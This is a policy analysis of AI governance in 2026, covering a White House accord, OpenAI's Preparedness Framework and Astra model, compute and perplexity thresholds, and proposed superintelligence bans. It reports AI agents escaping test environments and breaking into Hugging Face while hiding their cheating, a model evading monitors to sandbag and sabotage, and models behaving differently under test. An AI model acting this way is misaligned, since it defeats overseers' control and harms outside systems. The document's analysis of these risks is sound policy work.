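In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give national security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government cannot use this access to approve or block a release.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's new term for AI in general. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, adds that Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the accord asks each company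 that trains and deploys frontier models for four layers of control:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and that keep models from accessing computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether somebody fixes the problems they find.
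3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

On paper this goes further than either state law, since neither requires an outside auditor. But the accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Dario Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

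The accord originally had no dates either. The companies agreed on deadlines with the administration on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will "aim" for the board committee to meet to review compliance.

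The auditors have no deadline for finishing. They may start work a month before minimum standards exist, and the companies write those standards themselves. Under the accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, whereas under SB 53 information goes to the state and the public. Unless the companies publish the findings or pass them to officials, the audits could make individual companies safer without giving legislators any new evidence.

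Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to run this process. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. When Trump named them in October, the task force had no statutory authority and no budget.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. It has asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk, which *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about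 hacks, breaches and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The members discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

After an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, the task force took its first action, telling AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But the task force cannot fine anybody, so enforcement depends on Trump's influence over the companies and on the agencies its leaders run.

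### Where the chain can break

All of these rules rely heavily on tests. The *International AI Safety Report* found in February 2026 that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Suppose that one new model in ten would misbehave seriously in use, and that a test catches 90% of the bad models that do not recognise it. If none of them recognise it, a model that passes has about a 1% chance of being bad. If half of the bad models recognise the test and behave well, the chance is about 6%. If 95% of them do, it is 9.6%, almost the same as the 10% chance before the test.

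A law that requires only the publication of test results would produce weaker evidence as models get better at recognising tests, because they may behave differently when tested. Evidence from ordinary use, such as incident reports and the monitoring of deployed models, does not have this weakness, but it comes later, which is too late to prevent some harms.

Companies also report on themselves, though their record from 2026 is mixed. Mascellino notes that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI also disclosed test incidents. SB 53 probably did not require most of these disclosures, since nothing suggests that anyone was hurt. On the day of the accord, however, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings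 months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Whistleblower protection is meant to bring out such warnings, but New York's final law does not include any.

These incidents also show that the anticipated capabilities had partly arrived by December 2026. Models had entered outside systems without permission, but none was known to have permanently escaped its developer's control.

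Disclosure can bring penalties. The FTC has opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing organisation METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments. This supports the California working group's view that an existing agency can act on such evidence without a special AI law. But if companies and testers expect an honest report to lead to an investigation, they will have a reason to look less carefully or describe what they find more vaguely. A safe harbour for prompt and complete reports would reduce that problem, but it would also let some careless companies escape penalties.

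Finally, nobody has to act on the evidence. Under SB 53, a company could report honestly that its new model makes a biological weapon much easier to build, and California would have no duty to respond. Supporters can say, probably correctly, that this is why the law passed when its stricter predecessor did not, and why it imposes so little burden if the danger never appears. But as the worked case shows, a warning loses value in proportion to the chance that officials ignore it. *A Path* proposed a blueprint that would match responses to findings in advance, which would help, but neither state adopted one.

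From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the incident reports it receives. Summaries that describe serious incidents the companies had not already announced would show that the reporting duty is producing new evidence. If journalists and former employees keep revealing such incidents instead, the case for compulsory outside audits will be much stronger.

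## Rules that take effect when a capability appears

Neither state law obliges anyone to respond when a developer reports a dangerous new ability. An if-then commitment fills this gap by setting the response before anyone finds the ability. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained the idea in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The developer names a dangerous capability and the safeguards it would call for, and promises that if a model turns out to have the capability, it will hold back the model's release, or stop work on it, until those safeguards are ready. One of his examples was a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would then have to make sure customers could not easily get that help. Karnofsky (2024) used the same formula in a second paper that December. He thought even the strongest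 models of 2024 could not yet pose such risks.

People who disagree about when a capability will arrive can still agree on a commitment like this, because most of its cost comes only if the capability does arrive. In the earlier worked case, a rule cost 10, and the 5% probability of harm came from a 50% chance that the capability arrives and a 10% chance of harm if it does. A rule that takes effect only on arrival therefore has a 50% chance of costing 10 and otherwise costs nothing. If it prevents half of the permanent harm, it is better than waiting when more than 45% of the harm is permanent, compared with 95% for the same rule adopted at once. These figures assume that somebody notices the capability when it appears. If tests miss it in a quarter of cases, the rule loses a quarter of its advantage over waiting.

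### What a trigger consists of

A working trigger needs a named capability, a test for it, a safety margin, a required safeguard and a decision-maker. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes some version of each. Other developers have similar documents, and OpenAI borrowed some procedures from Anthropic and some criteria from Meta.

OpenAI names capabilities in three areas and sets two levels in each:

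| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cyberattacks | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems on its own, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
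| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Outperforms human researchers, or makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

An ability qualifies for this list only if it could plausibly lead to thousands of deaths or severe injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is a much higher threshold than SB 53 sets for a catastrophe. OpenAI must also be able to measure the ability. The harm must be immediate or irreparable, and it must not have been possible with the tools available in 2021.

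The test begins with automated exercises. OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. If the result is unclear, experts can test the model by hand or run laboratory studies. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best available tools, because a determined attacker would find ways around the refusals. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

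A safety margin allows for errors in the tests and for progress between them. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for new tests after each fourfold increase in effective computing power. A model could pass one test and grow almost fourfold before the next, so the developer has to set the warning level low enough to catch a model with about a quarter of the computing power needed to cross the threshold. OpenAI gives no such number and leaves the size of the margin to judgement. It starts work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and it applies its strictest rules to models it forecasts will become Critical.

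The required safeguards depend on the capability level. At High, OpenAI must reduce the risk sufficiently before it releases the model. At Critical, it must also do so during development, and must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this lets work resume once OpenAI has specified these measures, although another part of the framework also requires the safeguards to be good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, complained that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

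OpenAI makes these decisions internally. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the tests and makes a recommendation, senior management accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI may also weaken the safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must then announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. If every developer had this last condition, the least protective one could never use the exception, so they could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to one another. But if one company had no such rule, all the others could lower their safeguards to just above its level.

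### Compute thresholds

Nobody can test a model for a capability until the model is at least partly trained. Legislators who want duties to begin earlier usually set a compute threshold, based on the number of arithmetic operations in training. Developers can measure this number in advance because they have to plan and pay for the operations before training starts.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce any Europe-wide risks and report serious incidents. The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and the total includes later rounds of training. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they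 will take about 17 months to grow from the European threshold to the Californian one.

A simple formula gives the approximate number of operations. For each token of training text, meaning a word or part of a word, each of the model's parameters takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training program corrects it. The total is therefore about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, needs

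6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations.

This model is well above the EU's threshold and just below California's. Training it on 34 trillion tokens would put it above both. If the developer kept the original token count but used a common design in which only 50 billion parameters work on any one token, its training compute would fall to 9 × 10^24 operations, below both thresholds, although the model would still have 500 billion parameters.

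Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the central estimate, a developer could match the example model after two years with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and eight months later with about 5.6 × 10^24, which is below both lines.

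| Time for the required computation to halve | Operations needed after two years | Time until the same ability falls below the EU's line |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 3.2 × 10^24 | 16 months |
| 8 months | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 14 months | 2.7 × 10^25 | 44 months |

A fixed threshold for training-run size therefore becomes less accurate in two ways. As training runs grow, it covers more and more models, including many harmless ones. Meanwhile, a dangerous ability that first appeared above the threshold becomes achievable with training runs below it, just as it becomes cheap enough for smaller developers to copy. Lowering the threshold every year would keep the ability covered but would also bring in many small developers whose models pose no special danger.

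Training computation is also becoming a poorer guide to ability. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, can bring new capabilities with less training than before. Its framework covers any new model with an unexpectedly large gain in ability, including a small model that learned from a larger one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to comply with Californian and EU law, explains that the company's capability triggers do not depend on the legal compute thresholds.

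These are good reasons not to use a compute threshold to decide which safeguards a model needs, but regulators can still use one to decide which models need testing. Dario Amodei's proposal for compulsory tests of the largest models works this way. The EU also allows for mistakes in classification. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is not especially risky, and the Commission can add a risky model that falls below the threshold or change the threshold itself. In California, only the legislature can change the threshold.

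### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, when its models were well short of these levels. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. That summer, some of its agents got out of a test environment during a hacking exercise and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. It did not wait for proof that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, so the safety margin worked roughly as intended in this case.

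The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until there was a suitable standard for safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the company's response as a slowdown. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and let other work continue. It isolated its test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Whether this complied with the requirement to halt depends on whether a model that might be Critical counts as Critical, and on how complete OpenAI's new standard was when it let work continue. The company has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge.

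The effect of the trigger is also hard to separate from that of the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives both as reasons for slowing down. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. According to a later account, this pause came in the aftermath of the break-in. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, and staff were expected to pause the work if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false. The break-in probably made these measures easier to justify inside the company, and a trigger reached without such an accident might have had less effect.

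By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical definition, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives strong evidence for this. Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led exercises, it broke out of a well-defended browser when the browser opened a file, and it took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. The capability that OpenAI had anticipated in its framework therefore existed well before December 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* (2026) noted that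 the threshold had been theoretical until then.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying customers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

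The delay produced better safeguards. OpenAI built a test in which agents given very difficult tasks could cheat by attacking the systems around them, much as its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59%. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would still have about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer, so OpenAI also relies on filters and on detecting suspicious accounts.

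However, one of the main safeguards was weaker than it looked. OpenAI monitors the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and some of its sabotage also went undetected. OpenAI found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol when neither was told to break them, which is reassuring if Astra behaves the same way outside tests.

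Writing a trigger early should give a company time to design its safeguards calmly. OpenAI had more than two and a half years between its first framework and Astra, but it was still working out much of its response in the four weeks before the release. It had also expected to update the framework first but did not, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still under way on 18 August. A revision then could fix real gaps, but the company would be rewriting its limits just as they had begun to cost it money. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal use and public release. This fits what the break-in showed, that a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it.

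There was also a dispute about who had been watching for the threshold. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July, about a week before the Astra announcement. OpenAI denied it. According to Constantin's updated article, *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), both sides accept that separate leaders handle cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI says that all of them report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin was concerned that no single team now had an overview of all three areas. The change did not stop OpenAI from noticing that Astra might be Critical, since a specialist cyber team could do that alone. It would matter more for a danger that combines several areas, such as a model that hacks its way out of a test and then improves itself. When OpenAI released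 Astra, it had not announced a Critical model in either of the other two areas, and no such announcement is known from the next three months.

### A shared limit measured by perplexity

A company that stops on its own may lose ground to competitors. OpenAI slowed down in August, while Anthropic said its existing guardrails prevented misaligned behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of the two companies' usual roles. OpenAI has since promised to argue for compatible international rules on when AI development should slow or stop.

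On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, made a more specific proposal. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and at each limit they would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the limits would rise as confidence in safety improved and as people themselves became more capable. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, and Astra had become harder to monitor. OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass the check.

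This is still an if-then commitment, but the trigger is general ability instead of a particular danger. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring it by perplexity, which OpenAI would use alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on to the *n* tokens that actually come next in a text, its perplexity is

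(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen each token from four equally likely ones. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

The measure is easy to calculate, applies to any language model and changes smoothly, whereas people can disagree about whether a model "meaningfully" helps a novice. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, and colleagues found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 11% with every tenfold increase in training computation. At that rate, ten times the computation would lower a model's perplexity from 4 to about 3.4. Developers could therefore predict roughly when a larger model would reach a limit. They would have to test every model on the same text, make sure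 none had seen it in training, and adjust for differences in how models divide text into tokens.

But perplexity can't directly measure how far AI exceeds people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models predicted the next token better than people did, though the models were far less capable at most other things. Developers would still need other tests to find out which dangers appear at which level of perplexity.

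The measure is also easy to game. A developer near a limit would want its model to look worse than it is, and could, for example, train it to predict the test text badly without making it less useful.

A limit on perplexity could also lead developers to shift effort from a relatively predictable kind of training to reinforcement learning, which is riskier. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a developer could stay under the limit and keep increasing what its model can do. It can also teach a model to get its reward by cheating, and OpenAI paused this kind of training after the Hugging Face break-in.

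According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, OpenAI has decided to publish how its perplexity scores changed over time. OpenAI could do much to test whether perplexity tracks capability by comparing those scores with what its models can do. If models with similar perplexity differ widely in their ability to hack computer systems, a perplexity limit would need so many additional tests that it would add little to the triggers developers already have. If perplexity and hacking ability move closely together even after heavy reinforcement learning, the worry about reinforcement learning would be much weaker, though developers could still manipulate their scores. Neither result would show that the relationship holds for superintelligence, which did not yet exist in December 2026.

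## Bans on superintelligence before it is built

OpenAI's framework lets the company keep building until a dangerous ability appears or looks likely, and then requires better safeguards. In September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills that would forbid anyone to build superintelligence. Supporters of the bills fear that nobody could switch such a machine off, so a rule that took effect only once it existed would come too late. But a ban has to define in criminal law something nobody has seen, and the authorities have to recognise it before anyone finishes building it.

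ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the British bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September as the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September.

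| | British bill (May draft) | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that can seriously damage national security because it can defeat or get around the state's own forces | AI that beats people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or that could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Limits at earlier stages | Monitoring of computing capacity, precautions against four dangerous skills, a ban on automated AI research | A pause on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, and rules on "precursor characteristics" |
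| Who writes the detailed rules | The home secretary | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Longest prison sentence | Life | 20 years |
| Penalty for companies | £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | "Corporate death penalty" |
| Duty abroad | Seek a worldwide ban | Seek international agreements on a ban |

### The British bill

The May 2026 draft of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by what it could do to the state, without reference to human intelligence. An AI system qualifies if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

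ControlAI published its proposed text the day before Sobel introduced the bill, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes the September definition, which has "capability" where the May draft has "capabilities". The firm's outline of the offences, the controls on precursors and the duty to seek a treaty also matches the May draft. The finer details given here come from the May draft, and later versions may differ.

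Most of the draft deals with "precursors", meaning things that might lead to superintelligence:

- Resources, which must include computing capacity for AI. Suppliers that the home secretary designates must record who uses this capacity, how much they use and, as far as the supplier knows, what for.
- Skills, of which the draft names four: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the system can exercise it without meaningful human direction.
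- "Accelerants", of which the draft names one, automated AI research.

Anyone who develops superintelligence, intentionally or recklessly, could go to prison for life. The same maximum applies to deploying or operating it, and to intentionally working on automated AI research. A company with a turnover of £10 billion could be fined £1 billion, plus about £1.4 million for each day the offence continued. The court would also have to order the model destroyed, unless it was needed as evidence. Concealing information from the authorities carries up to two years in prison. Developers who fail to take the required precautions against the four skills face only a fine. The clause that sets this fine refers to the wrong subsection, one of several errors that Parliament would have to correct.

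Good intentions are no defence to the intentional offence. For the recklessness offence, the court presumes a substantial risk of superintelligence if the developer's work has materially improved one of the four skills. The prosecution would still have to show that the developer ignored the risk or took it unreasonably. When judging recklessness, the court may give credit for extra precautions that prevent superintelligence, but not for precautions that would make it safer once it existed, such as work on controlling it.

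Before prescribing precautions against the four skills, the home secretary must give Parliament a "precautionary assessment" that explains how each skill might improve, how each precaution would reduce that risk, why the precautions are adequate together, and why they are no stricter than necessary. The home secretary must review it at least every six months. This is a sensible answer to the evidence dilemma, because the government can act on reasoning where evidence is thin but must publish that reasoning and keep correcting it. However, six months is a long time in AI. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four to seven months, it grows by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 between reviews. The duty also does not cover the ban itself or the offence of automating research, and neither has a review date.

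### The American bill

Sanders and Casar changed their main definition in the three weeks between announcing the bill and introducing it. Their early September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. The bill as introduced covers systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Matching people across a broad range of tasks is close to the usual meaning of AGI, so the first version would probably have banned AGI as well.

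Both versions have a second test, which a system meets if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The British definition is similar, but it refers to one country's authorities rather than all of humanity.

The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the same compute threshold as in the EU's AI Act. Stan reports that the pause would begin at once and last until the new department was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Companies could then build or sell advanced AI only under a charter from the department. They would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

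The pause has no end date, so its length would depend on how quickly the government could recruit. The Pentagon's responsible AI office struggled to fill even ten posts, and a department would need far more people with the same scarce skills. A president could shorten the pause by hiring quickly and approving weak rules, or prolong it by leaving a few posts empty.

The sponsors compare the 20-year prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A "corporate death penalty" usually means the state dissolves the company.

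### Testing the definitions on the AI of December 2026

Whether the American bill would already cover the best AI models depends on which people it compares them with. Suppose the new department drew up a list of 100 cognitive tasks, and a model did better than a typical adult on 80 of them but better than the leading specialist on only 30. The model would be a superintelligence compared with typical adults, but well short of one compared with specialists. Few adults could match the AI models of December 2026 at mathematics or programming, so the strongest models quite possibly met the definition already if the comparison is with typical adults, though not if it is with the best specialists in most fields.

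The earlier "match or exceed" wording would have been harder for companies to escape. OpenAI welcomed people to "the AGI era" when it released GPT-6 Astra in September, and a prosecutor could have quoted that in court. Under the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so a broad reading could have led to the destruction of products in daily use.

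American courts interpret unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour and can strike down laws that are too vague for people to follow. So they would probably choose the narrower reading, if they upheld the definition at all. Congress could avoid the problem by specifying the comparison group and the tasks.

The "precursor characteristics" are easier to find in existing systems. Roll Call lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. OpenAI's agents showed deception in the Hugging Face break-in last summer. More than a thousand took part, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), and they tried to hide their cheating while acknowledging to one another that they were breaking their instructions. Casar described the bill as banning systems with such characteristics,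 but Stan reports that the bill's summary treats self-modification as a warning sign. If the bill does ban such systems, it would apply to some existing models however it defines superintelligence.

The British definition avoids comparisons with people, but applying it requires showing in advance that a system could defeat the police and the army. For a criminal conviction, the prosecution would have to prove this beyond reasonable doubt. The draft lets government inspectors test a system without the company watching, and forbids the company from keeping details of the test, so that developers cannot train the next model to pass. This would help against dishonest companies, but not against a model that detects a test and behaves differently during it.

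The home secretary could act much more easily. A reasonable belief that one of the four skills is approaching a level that threatens national security would be enough to order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months, and the home secretary could renew the order. This emergency power is a capability trigger, so the government could use it before anyone had been harmed and even if the developer had broken no rule.

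The British definition of superintelligence might also cover more than its drafters intended. A skill counts as a precursor only if the system can exercise it independently, but the definition of superintelligence has no such condition. A hacking model that criminals direct might therefore qualify if it could seriously damage national security by getting round the police. In November, the prime minister's office said that an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions appeared to have involved AI tools. Calling such tools superintelligent would be odd, and a court would probably try to avoid it. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, an earlier proposal from Sobel, avoided this problem by covering only systems that can "autonomously" compromise national security, escape oversight and upend international stability.

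### Would AI-assisted research be a crime?

Under the British draft, an AI system does automated research if it chooses or materially influences the goals, designs or methods, and no person has specified or approved these before each important stage. An engineer who asks a model to write some code for a training program and then checks the result would not be committing an offence, but one who tells a group of agents to find a better training method overnight and reads what they did in the morning probably would be. The offence does not require the research to succeed or the company to be aiming at superintelligence.

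Much ordinary AI-assisted work in December 2026 was of the first kind, but the second kind was common enough at leading companies that the offence would have required some of them to reorganise their British research. They could comply by having a person approve each stage. The draft does not require that person to understand the experiments, and if agents propose hundreds a day, the person might approve them without thinking.

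Some older methods are also near the boundary. Engineers have long used software that tries many versions of a neural network and keeps the best one. A person chooses the search method in advance, so this is probably legal, but a system that invented its own search method might not be. The draft also covers AI that designs specialised chips, if it works with the same degree of autonomy.

Computer security is a harder case, because a firm might train a model to break into systems on its own so that the owners can fix the weaknesses before attackers find them. The draft treats work designed to materially improve a model's ability to hack independently as facilitating superintelligence. The maximum sentence is life in prison, and a beneficial purpose is no defence. A licence for supervised defensive research would fix this, but it would also give companies a way to continue some of the work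 the bill is meant to stop.

In both countries, the definition of superintelligence would affect companies less than the limits at earlier stages would. Years before anyone builds a superintelligence, prosecutors can count training operations or check whether a person approved an experiment.

### The ban on blinding lasers

Governments banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted on 13 October 1995, prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. It took effect in 1998, and more than 100 states have joined, including the United States, China and Russia. No war since then is known to have involved large-scale blinding by laser.

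Blinding lasers were further along when they were banned than superintelligence is now. A Chinese company was offering a portable one for sale in 1995, and the US Army was developing its own, which it cancelled that autumn. But there were no battlefield casualties yet. The Red Cross brought together eye doctors, military officers and other experts, who could predict the injuries from existing medical knowledge about lasers and the retina. The ban is good evidence that governments can act on foreseeable harm.

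Several features of the protocol also made agreement easier. It defines blindness as vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes open, which an eye doctor can measure. A person with such vision can't make out at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200. Armies kept the lasers they valued most, those for measuring distances and guiding weapons, and accidental blinding by those lasers is not a violation. The protocol bans only the use and transfer of blinding lasers, so states may still develop and build them, and no inspectors check whether they do.

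Few of these conditions hold for superintelligence. There is no agreed way to measure it, and the same general abilities that make a system useful may make it dangerous, so legislators can't easily separate permitted uses from forbidden ones. A ban on use would not be enough if the danger begins during development. Blinding lasers gave armies only a modest advantage over other weapons, and some governments would probably have done without them anyway. Companies and governments expect enormous gains from more capable AI, so they have much stronger reasons to refuse a ban or break one secretly.

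### The unfinished talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are a closer comparison, because militaries want them and there is no agreed definition. The US Department of Defense adopted Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It permits these weapons, but they must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve most new systems before development and again before use.

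This anticipatory policy was flexible. The Pentagon could adopt it without forecasting which weapons would be developed, because the review applies to whatever engineers propose. The weakness is that officials must interpret the word "appropriate" in each case. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, when the pressure to accept a poorly tested weapon is likely to be greatest.

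Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons since 2014, under the same convention that produced the laser protocol. They work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In 2019 they endorsed 11 non-binding guiding principles. One obstacle has been deciding which weapons the rules should cover. Since about 1980, some ships have carried guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and Israel's Harpy drone, from the 1990s, searches for radars and attacks them without an operator choosing each one. A broad treaty would ban weapons that navies have relied on for decades, while a narrow one might miss most of the new ones. The American superintelligence bill involves the same choice between a broad and a narrow definition.

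In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. On 24 November 2026 he was still asking them to start negotiating one, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He told the Security Council that current wars had become proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting. The weapons arrived while diplomats were still discussing terminology, and each army that adopts them has one more reason to oppose a ban. That supports Collingridge's view that control gets harder with time. It is weaker evidence that an earlier treaty was possible, since the same powers had reservations at the start.

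### Objections to the bills, and the sponsors' replies

The tests above suggest that critics who find the terms vague have a good case. The sponsors mostly leave the details to regulators. British ministers would set the level of each dangerous skill that counts as evidence of an offence, and a scientific board would advise the American department. Officials could then update the rules, but legislators would have to approve severe penalties before anyone knows exactly what conduct they cover.

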